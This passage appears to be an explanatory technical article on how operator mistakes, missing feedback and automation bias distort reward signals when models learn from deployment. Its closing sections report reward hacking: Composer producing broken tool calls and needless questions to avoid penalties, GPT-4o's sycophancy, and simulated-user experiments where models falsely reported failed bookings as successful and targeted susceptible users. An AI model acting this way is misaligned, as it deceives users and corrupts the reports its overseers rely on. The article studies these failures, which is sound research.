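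The correction fixes the average reward, but each of the 68 false alarms that operators marked right still receives a reward of 1.143. It also raises the variance of the rewards to 0.498, about 2.3 times the 0.218 of error-free marks, so the 500 marks estimate the average about as precisely as 218 error-free ones would. The correction also depends on accurate error rates. If the plant had estimated the false acceptance rate as 0.16 or 0.24 instead of 0.2, it would have put the number of correct flags at 178 or 139.

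Mistakes are especially harmful on the line because the inspector marks only flagged parts. Suppose the plant uses the earlier values of +1 for a right flag, −0.25 for a wrong one and 0 for an unjudged pass. The model should then flag a part when the chance of a defect is above 20%. With this inspector, however, a false alarm earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average, so the model can flag every part without penalty. Applying the correction first changes the values for right and wrong flags to 1.18 and −0.61 and restores the 20% threshold. If the plant trains on relabeled photographs instead, each photograph marked as a defect should count about twice as much as one marked as a false alarm, rather than four times as much.

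### Why GRPO needs a different correction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction. The corrected rewards of 1.143, −0.286, −0.286 and 1.143 give the same advantages as the uncorrected marks of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had. They tested this on a small text-only model learning school mathematics, with automatically checked answers and the same error rates as the invented inspector. The model reached 78.4% accuracy with clean rewards and 75.7% with noisy ones. The simple correction alone gave 75.4%, and also adjusting the spread gave 77.9%. In another test, a different model did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with clean ones (65.7%). They suggest that the correction discourages overfitting, but the difference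 could also come from large variation between runs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that needs only the false rejection rate. With a rate of 0.1, it gives answers marked right a weight of 0.1 and answers marked wrong a weight of −0.9. Answers that are actually right then average zero, and those that are actually wrong average −0.7. This works when every answer gets a mark. But it would suit the line's flags poorly, because it would discourage false alarms without encouraging correct flags, and the model would gradually stop flagging.

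### When mistakes depend on the answer

If every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every right one equally likely to be rejected, mistakes only weaken the training signal. As before, subtracting a baseline $b$ (an expected reward) doesn't change the average on-policy update, and neither does the constant $f_a$. The expected policy gradient becomes

$$E[(m-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = (1-f_a-f_r)\,E[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta],$$

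which has the right direction and, with the invented inspector, 70% of its full size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of $1-f_a-f_r$ decides what GRPO learns. A positive value means slower learning, zero means none, and a negative value means the model gets worse. Their experiments on a text-only programming task matched this prediction.

How often operators make mistakes usually depends on the answer they are judging. Suppose technicians who ask what a warning light means accept a fluent wrong answer 60% of the time and a terse right one 55% of the time. Training on their marks favors the wrong answer, and collecting more marks only makes that preference more certain. The correction above changes the rates to 57% and 50%, so training still favors the wrong answer. The plant would have to measure error rates separately for fluent and terse answers,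 or have someone check the answers against the manual.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by an automatic checker on text-only arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model started writing code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

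Errors tied to particular answers aren't always so damaging. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with stricter tests. The models didn't produce more of the wrong programs during the 400 training steps tested. Rewarding a wrong answer does limited harm if the model seldom gives that answer or can't easily learn to give it.

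### Experiments on noisy rewards

The most relevant multimodal test is in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with some of the labels deliberately wrong. The tasks were finding the right place to click on a screenshot and identifying pet breeds. Software gave the rewards by comparing each answer with the label, so no operators were involved.

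| Share of wrong labels | Screenshots, GRPO | Screenshots, two-stage method | Pet breeds, GRPO | Pet breeds, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6% | – | 59.2% | – |
| 0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 82.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 54.7% | 54.3% |

Xu and colleagues developed the two-stage method, which encourages varied answers early in training and confident ones later. It helped with screenshots but made little difference with pets. Even with every label wrong, it raised screenshot accuracy from 70.6% to 75.8%, so some of its benefit doesn't come from the labels.

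Plain GRPO lost little accuracy with 20% of the labels wrong, but an inspector's errors are probably more harmful, because an inspector who accepts a false alarm rewards a mistake that the model makes. The wrong labels in these tests were random breeds or random areas of the screen, which the model would rarely choose. Most of them therefore gave every answer in the group a reward of zero, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

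Text-only experiments have produced conflicting results on how much noise is tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the rewards of whole groups of answers in a programming task. Average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of training without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Operators' mistakes affect individual rewards, however, and Gupta and Joshi report from the same line of experiments that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

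Real human mistakes did more damage in Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found mistakes in 372 (62%) of 600 examples of questions translated into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Cai and colleagues' correction method gave no consistent improvement, and in a separate mathematics test it didn't help much even with the true error rates.

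Cai and colleagues had much better results when the errors depended on the format of the answer. Uncorrected training lowered a small mathematics model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with their correction raised it to 31.9%. The difference is probably due to the kind of error. An incorrect reference query penalizes the right answer to that question every time, and an overall error rate doesn't show which questions are affected. A plant with a few hundred doubtful marks would do better to have someone check them than to rely on a correction formula.

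### Comparisons with flipped labels

If an operator compares two descriptions and presses the wrong button, the label is flipped. Robust DPO corrects for this by assuming that every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal L(\text{as labeled}) - \epsilon\,\mathcal L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

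where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary DPO loss. This is the same correction as before with both error rates equal to $\epsilon$. At 20%, the labeled order gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed order −0.33. At 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

Most of the evidence comes from text. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that robust DPO lost quality more slowly than ordinary DPO but still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. Newer methods estimate which comparisons are suspect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as length to predict each label's chance of being flipped, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspect comparisons less weight. In simulations with random flips, the simpler robust DPO achieved most of the reliability-weighted method's gain over ordinary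 DPO. Its relative error was only 0.03 higher than the reliability-weighted method's, while ordinary DPO's was 0.25 higher.

*Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train multimodal reward models that leaves out examples on which the model's own responses are very uncertain. The resulting reward model beat earlier ones on three benchmarks. But like KTO, this filter could discard difficult examples along with mislabeled ones.

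### When averaging is the wrong remedy

Suppose inspectors make 70 comparisons of descriptions a week and always prefer the short one, while repair technicians make 30 and always prefer the detailed one. The pooled data favors short descriptions 70% of the time, and training to raise a reward fitted to the pooled data would give everyone short descriptions. Robust DPO with $\epsilon = 0.3$ would make this worse by treating the technicians' choices as mistakes, as if everyone preferred short descriptions. Dawid-Skene could also classify the technicians as unreliable.

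Reward models can also hide the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. An engineer looking only at the scores wouldn't know that the technicians had objected.

The plant could train a separate reward model for each group. The technicians' model would then get 30 comparisons a week instead of 100, so collecting the same amount of data would take more than three times as long. Over the same period, averages based on the technicians' data would have about 1.8 times the random error.

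A conditional reward model serves both groups and takes the reader's role as an extra input. It needs less data than separate models because it can learn what the groups have in common, such as a dislike of invented scratches, from both groups' comparisons. But the vision-language model also needs the reader's role as input, and engineers have to test every update for each role. This is manageable with two roles, but if each of 20 inspectors had a separate reward, most of the rewards would have too little data for training or testing.

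The model's answers should vary with the reader only on matters of preference. If marks conflict over whether a part has a crack, the plant should examine the part again, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks. Whether a 2.5 mm scratch is acceptable may depend on the customer. If it does, the model's input and the inspector's screen should both include the customer's limit, so that each flag has one correct mark.

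## When feedback is systematically biased

The corrections for operator mistakes work only if the plant can measure those mistakes. Some errors never reach the log because nobody looks at the parts where they occur. Others arise because people see the model's answer before judging it, or because those who give feedback differ from those who don't. Collecting more of the same feedback does not fix any of these problems.

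### A higher score with more missed defects

On the hypothetical production line, the inspector sees the 500 flags but none of the 40 defective parts that the model passes. Suppose the plant uses the original reward of +1 for a correct flag, −1 for a wrong flag and 0 for no flag, and training produces a checkpoint that flags far fewer parts.

| | Current checkpoint | Quieter checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
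| Right flags | 160 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 340 | 10 |
| Total reward | −180 | +80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 90% |
| Missed defects (not in the log) | 40 | 110 |

The reward and the share of right flags have both improved, and the plant can't see that misses have nearly tripled.

The quieter checkpoint avoids 330 false alarms but misses 70 more defects, so it is worse only for plants where a miss is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the plant could change the wrong-flag reward to −0.1. The current checkpoint would then score 126 and the quieter one 89. This reward accounts for misses without anyone inspecting the passed parts, because each defect caught is one fewer missed.

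But the new reward doesn't show which of the passed parts were defective. If the model passes every part with a hairline crack, the log contains no judged photographs of hairline cracks, whatever the rewards are.

### Auditing the parts that the model passed

To find missed defects, the plant can have an inspector judge an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random with a known probability. If the software draws 200 of the day's 9,500 passed parts, each part has a 2.1% chance of selection. Each judged part gets a weight of 9,500/200 = 47.5 because it represents that many passed parts.

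The general rule is to divide each result by its chance of selection. If $r_i$ is 1 for a missed defect and 0 for a sound part, and $p_i$ is the chance of selecting part $i$, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M = \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{r_i}{p_i}.$$

Part $i$ enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and then contributes $r_i/p_i$, so on average it contributes exactly $r_i$. The average is therefore right for any probabilities, as long as the plant knows them and none is zero.

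The audit finds an average of 200 × 40/9,500 = 0.84 misses a day, which scales up to 0.84 × 47.5 = 40 misses among all 9,500 parts. A single day's estimate is nearly useless, since the audit finds no misses on 43% of days and the estimate is then zero. The random error is 43 for one day but about 10 for a 20-day average. For the quieter checkpoint, the same 20-day average would be about 110 with an error of 16, so the plant could tell the two checkpoints apart within a month. Checking 200 parts at 4 seconds each takes 13 minutes a day.

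The plant can also train on the audited parts. With a weight of 1 on each flagged part and 47.5 on each audited one, the 700 judged photographs represent all 10,000. A single missed defect with a weight of 47.5 can dominate a batch, so the plant should train on several weeks of audits at once, or cap the weights in training and keep the full weights for measurement.

Because missed defects are rare, false reports of them can easily outnumber real ones. An inspector who wrongly calls 1% of sound parts defective would make about two false reports a day, compared with 0.84 real ones. The plant should re-examine every reported miss, for example under a microscope.

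Sampling suspicious images more heavily finds many more misses for the same effort. We again assume that 20 of the 40 missed defects are among the 266 passed parts that a second model rated as suspicious.

| How the plant picks 200 passed parts | Weights | Misses found per day | Estimated misses per day | Random error, one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 9,500 | 47.5 | 0.84 | 40 | 43 |
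| 100 from the 266 suspicious parts, 100 from the other 9,234 | 2.66 and 92.3 | 7.7 | 40 | 43 |
| All 200 from the suspicious parts | 1.33 | 15 | 20 | 2.5 |

Splitting the sample evenly finds nine times as many misses as the purely random audit and, here, estimates the total just as precisely. Auditing only suspicious parts finds the most misses, but its estimate of the total is half the true number, and that estimate looks the most reliable because its random error is so small. Under that audit, the other 9,234 parts have no chance of selection, so the plant would never learn about a defect that both models miss. Some of the audit therefore has to stay random, even though the 100 random parts reveal a missed defect only about once every five days.

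### The apple-tasting problem

Theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992 and 2000 on a toy problem about a packing plant. A learner looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it, which is the only way to find out if it is good or bad. Spam filtering has the same structure if people check only the messages on one side of the filter. On the inspection line, flagging a part corresponds to tasting an apple.

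*Apple Tasting* (2023) measures success by regret, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best fixed rule in some class. A class of rules is learnable if the expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the extra mistakes per round shrink toward zero. A model that wrongly concludes early on that hairline cracks are harmless, and so never flags one, fails this test because it makes another mistake with every crack and never receives the feedback that would correct it. To learn, it must sometimes flag parts it would otherwise pass.

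These exploratory flags don't have to be random. Nearly all earlier algorithms relied on randomness, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proved that a deterministic algorithm can learn any class that is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every correct answer. A plant still has good reason to audit at random, because deterministic selection gives most parts no chance of being audited, and the weighted estimate then fails. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses which item to consider next, as a plant could when working through stored photographs. This learner still gets no feedback on the items it passes.

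The theory assumes that each revealed label is correct and that the learner has to predict "1" to see it. An audit removes the second requirement, because an inspector can examine a passed part without the model raising a false alarm.

The effect of missing feedback also depends on the kind of model. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tested operator corrections to PatchCore, an image-only inspection system. PatchCore stores features of small patches from photographs of good parts and flags any photograph with a patch whose features are too far from all those stored. When an operator marks a false alarm, the software adds patches from that photograph to the store. When the system started with ten photographs of good parts, corrections closed a median of 66% of the performance gap to a system built from the full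 training set, and significantly improved performance in 12 of 15 product categories.

The study simulated the operator with software that used the correct labels to collect the system's errors, including missed defects, and presented them one at a time, which no real plant could do. But the entire gain came from correcting false alarms, and corrections to missed defects had almost no effect. A real inspector sees the false alarms, so the result may hold in practice. It probably won't apply to a vision-language model that has to recognize and describe a hairline crack, because such a model needs examples of cracks as well as of good parts.

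### Agreeing with the model

Even when somebody judges a part, the model's answer can influence the judgement through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly. The best recent evidence comes from radiology, where experts also search images for rare defects, though the systems studied were not learning from the radiologists' answers.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180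 (33.9%).

Adding a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI cut these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. Each radiologist read the same mammograms three times, with the heatmaps last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also made the AI err far more often than a deployed system would and included many more cancers than a screening clinic sees. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experts, but 36% is a poor estimate for a plant's own inspectors.

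Suppose the line's inspector marked a third of the false alarms as correct because the model had flagged them. The log would contain 273 flags marked correct instead of 160, and the day's reward would be +46 instead of −180. Training would reinforce 113 of the model's mistakes, and the next checkpoint would make them with more confidence.

People can be influenced just as much by what a model fails to flag. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British mammogram readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. For 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so they were not following its false alarms.

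Both changes would also occur if readers had become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, and no control group read the cases twice without AI. However, the eye-tracking data suggest that the AI caused the changes. Readers moved their gaze less often on the cancers the AI had missed, and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that their visual search changed only where the AI was wrong.

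In the audit, an inspector who knows that the model passed all 200 parts is in the same position as a reader whose AI has marked nothing. If inspectors behaved like these readers, the audit's estimate would be about 28 misses a day when they didn't know the model's verdict and 16 when they did. Inverse-probability weights correct for how the parts were chosen, so they can't correct this error in the inspectors' judgement.

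Findings from other studies differ on how much experience protects radiologists from being swayed by AI errors. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read brain scans both without AI and after seeing its findings. Without AI, the three least experienced were certain that 63% of the AI's false findings were harmless. With AI, they were certain of only 23%. The figure for the three most experienced didn't change. Experience gave less protection in an earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* In that experiment, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which established trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers were 45.5% accurate on those 12, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion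 was right.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate in pathology, where wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements in 7% of cases, though experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight on average. A plant therefore can't assume the size or direction of this bias and has to measure it in its own inspectors.

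Measurement also has to continue, because continual learning keeps changing the model. In an editorial on the mammogram study that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experts who are used to a good AI system may overlook changes after a software update. She recommends testing the system regularly on a separate set of cases that represents the local population.

### Judging before the answer appears

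The obvious remedy is to ask the inspector for a judgement before showing the model's answer. The software has to save the inspector's first judgement permanently, because a third of the wrong recommendations in Pesapane's experiment led radiologists to change answers they had already got right.

If the screen shows only flagged parts, the inspector knows what the model decided even when the word "defect" is hidden. The plant can mix the 500 flagged parts with the 200 audited ones, show them in random order, and hide the model's outline and description until the inspector has chosen "Defect", "No defect" or "Cannot tell". The inspector can still guess that the model flagged most of the parts, but can't tell which ones.

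Judging each flag before seeing the model's answer takes more time. In the aneurysm study, radiologists needed an average of 179 seconds per scan without AI, 32% more than the 136 seconds they needed with it. If the same ratio held on the line, and the inspector's usual 4 seconds per flag were with the answer visible, judging all 500 flags this way would add about 11 minutes a day. Doing so for a random 100 flags would add only about two minutes, and comparing those marks with the marks on the other 400 would show how much the model's answer influences the inspector.

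Hiding the model's answer can also make feedback less accurate. With AI help, radiologists found 97% of aneurysms instead of 88%, mainly because the least experienced readers had missed so many without it. An inspector may likewise overlook a tiny scratch until the model outlines it. The form should therefore record the inspector's first answer, then show the outline and record a second answer separately. If the inspector changes "No defect" to "Defect", the outline may have revealed a real scratch or led the inspector to see one that isn't there. The model should get no reward for these parts until a second inspector who hasn't seen the outline has checked them.

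Feedback can also be biased when one response takes more work than another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for emissions figures in tables from company reports. Those who had to supply the right value whenever they marked a suggestion wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference.

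The form described earlier has a similar weakness because it sometimes asks for a reason when an inspector marks a false alarm. The question is optional, but inspectors may learn that marking "Defect" gets them to the next part faster. Asking an equally short question after the same share of "Defect" marks would remove that advantage. Asking for all the reasons at the end of the shift would also remove it, but inspectors may have forgotten them by then.

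### Biased signals from Meta's chat characters

Users' reactions in a consumer product can be biased in several ways at once. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters can also generate images, but the feedback and training described here concern their written replies. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in live tests.

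The team trained small models to predict how users would react to a reply. Two of the predictions seemed good enough to use: whether the user would give a thumbs up, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both mostly agreed with a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators. But Nie and colleagues found four biases in these signals:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, but often gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The predictor therefore preferred long answers to useful questions.
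- **Endings.** Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in heart reactions, and it can teach a model flattery.
- **Different kinds of conversation.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
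- **Earlier turns.** The predictor paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had already seemed and too little to the latest reply.

A visual assistant for technicians could have all four. A technician who photographs a blurred control panel is unlikely to reward "Could you take a closer picture?", even when that is the best answer.

The clearest warning came from version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%), and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce kinds of replies that the first reward model couldn't score reliably.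 They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aim for a new version to score higher than the previous one about 60% of the time, and no more than 65%.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team did not use the thumbs-up and continuation predictions as direct rewards. The annotators' preferences remained the main source of reward. The predictions only help rank several candidate replies to the same message, and the model then learns to imitate the best one if its score is high enough.

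Ranking replies to the same message removes some of the bias. If the predictor adds 0.3 to every reply in a romantic role-play, or to every reply to an already happy user, the order of the candidates stays the same. The preferences for long answers and for goodbyes remain, because they depend on the reply itself. Ranking limits their effect by selecting only among replies that existing models produce, whereas direct reinforcement learning can keep pushing replies further in the same direction. Version 12 wasn't a clean test of the thumbs-up predictor, so it's unclear how badly a moderate direct reward would have worked.

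### Heavy users and people who never respond

The people who give the most feedback may want different things from everyone else. Suppose 100 technicians use the visual assistant for a month. Ten experts rate 50 answers each and prefer a bare fault code. The other 90 rate two answers each and prefer an explanation. The experts supply 500 of the 680 ratings, so about 74% of the feedback favors fault codes, although 90% of the technicians want explanations.

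Training on this log makes the answers shorter. If half of the other technicians then stop using the assistant, the experts' share of the next month's ratings rises to 85%. The average rating also rises because dissatisfied technicians have left, so a manager who looked only at the log would conclude that the update had worked.

Weighting each technician equally would reverse the result, as it did for the inspectors' marks on faint scratches, but equal weighting isn't always the right target. If the experts handle most of the urgent repairs, the plant may want to weight by repairs instead. It has to choose deliberately, because counting ratings gives the most influence to whoever submits the most ratings. Where the two groups need different answers, the model can take the reader's role as an input, as with the inspectors and repair technicians.

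Nie and colleagues limited such imbalances when they selected conversations for training. No character could account for more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% had to be opening messages. They also balanced regions, languages and conversation lengths so the model would serve newcomers as well as heavy users. Even so, their reward model favored English replies to messages in Hindi, and the characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. After the team collected extra comparisons to correct this, the failure rate on a set of difficult examples fell from 75% to 1.5%.

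Attitudes toward AI can matter as much as language or expertise. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did. People who were skeptical of AI caught more of its errors, and people who favored automation accepted too many. A plant that asks for volunteers to train its model will probably get more enthusiasts than skeptics, so the feedback would be too generous even if every volunteer's marks counted equally. Assigning the work by rota avoids this self-selection.

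Reweighting can't correct for people who never give feedback, for the same reason it can't correct for parts that have no chance of an audit. If 30 of the 100 technicians never rate an answer, the plant has to pick a few of them at random each month and ask whether the assistant's last answer helped them fix the machine.

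## When the model learns to exploit the feedback

Biased feedback does more harm once a model trains on it, because training favors the answers that score highest, even when they score well for the wrong reason. This is called reward hacking, and the unnecessary goodbyes of Han and colleagues' chatbot were an example. If a model occasionally produces an answer that scores higher than it should, training will make that answer more common, even if the model doesn't understand the reward or intend to cheat.

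### Why training finds the gaps

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training eventually multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{d/\lambda}$, where $d$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a visual assistant tells a technician that a warning light is harmless in one answer out of 1,000. This reassurance is usually wrong, but technicians like it, so it gets a reward 0.5 higher than a careful answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the reassurance by 148, and it then appears in 13% of answers. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it appears in 96%. Engineers who read 200 answers before training would have an 82% chance of never seeing it.

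Training a deployed model adds more ways for the reward to go wrong, because the reward also depends on which answers the software records, which it discards as faulty, and how long it waits for a reaction. If it waits an hour for complaints, an answer that causes a breakdown the next day still earns full reward.

### Cursor's coding model

The clearest public examples come from a March 2026 post by Jackson and colleagues about Composer, the text-only coding model they update as often as every five hours. Users get a new checkpoint only if it shows no significant decline on tests that include the company's own CursorBench.

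In the live comparison described earlier, which used Composer 1.5, users kept more of the model's edits and complained less, and response delays fell by 10.3%. But Jackson and colleagues found two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad rewards.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward.

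Discarding examples with broken calls can indirectly make such calls more likely, because negative rewards make genuine attempts less likely and the probability they lose goes to other outputs, including broken calls. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping these examples and treating them as negative.

A visual assistant could develop the same habit if it had to mark the faulty component on a photograph. Suppose the software discards any answer whose coordinates fall outside the image. On crowded control panels, the assistant marks the right component 30% of the time, so with rewards of +1 and −1 a genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average. A discarded answer earns 0, which is better. Penalizing out-of-image coordinates with −1 makes a genuine attempt the better choice.

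#### Unnecessary questions

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

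A vision-language assistant could exploit feedback by repeatedly asking for another photograph. Suppose technicians mark wrong diagnoses, which receive a reward of −1, but leave correct ones unmarked, so those receive 0. Any diagnosis that might be wrong then has a negative average reward, while a request for another photograph receives 0. The assistant would learn to ask every time, even when the first photograph was clear.

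One remedy is to score the whole exchange +1 if the final diagnosis is right and −1 if it is wrong, then subtract 0.1 for each extra photograph.

| First photograph | Chance of a right diagnosis now | Chance after another photograph | Average reward for answering now | Average reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 40% | 90% | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Clear | 90% | 90% | +0.8 | +0.7 |

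With this reward, the assistant now benefits from asking only when the first photograph is blurred. The same reward would also help with the opposite problem at Meta, where useful clarifying questions earned no reward.

A reward for a whole exchange becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Cursor explains in a post about the later Composer 2.5 that one invalid tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore added text feedback for individual mistakes. It inserts a reminder at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, which lowers a teacher model's probability of choosing the wrong tool. Training then moves Composer's probabilities toward the teacher's for that step only. For the visual assistant, the reminder could be the photograph's width and height.

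### The GPT-4o update

Composer's exploits came from faults in the software that calculated its reward. A reward can also fail when users sincerely like an answer that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which made it much more sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o accepts images, but the problem was in its conversation.

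OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

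A small change in reward weights can make training start to favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.2 above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on the thumbs reward, the candid reply leads by 0.13. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply leads by 0.01.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

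The live test was a weak check because OpenAI's live tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures. If the new reward had trained the model to win users' approval, those ratings would have improved.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many people.

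OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs reward contributed. Such a reward could still teach a visual assistant to agree with users who are wrong. For example, a technician who photographs a wet valve and writes "That's just condensation, right?" may reward the assistant for agreeing, then discover a week later that the valve was leaking.

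### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied an extreme version of this problem with text-only models and simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model replied to users in invented situations, drawn from about 128,000 that another AI model had written.
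2. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. Software labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations good and the lowest-rated sixteenth bad.
4. The model trained on these labels with KTO.

The users wanted support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about trying something risky, or answers to political questions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In the booking test, the reservation tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. A visual assistant whose zoom tool had failed could similarly learn to claim it had examined the component closely.

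#### Targeting a small group

Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible in the tests about personal problems. These users' background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

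Susceptible users were a small percentage, but that didn't protect them because the model could distinguish them from other users. Suppose a harmful reply gains three rating points with a susceptible user and loses three with anyone else. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, giving the reply to everyone raises the average rating only when more than half of users are susceptible. A model that can distinguish them gains three points each time it gives the reply to a susceptible user, however few there are.

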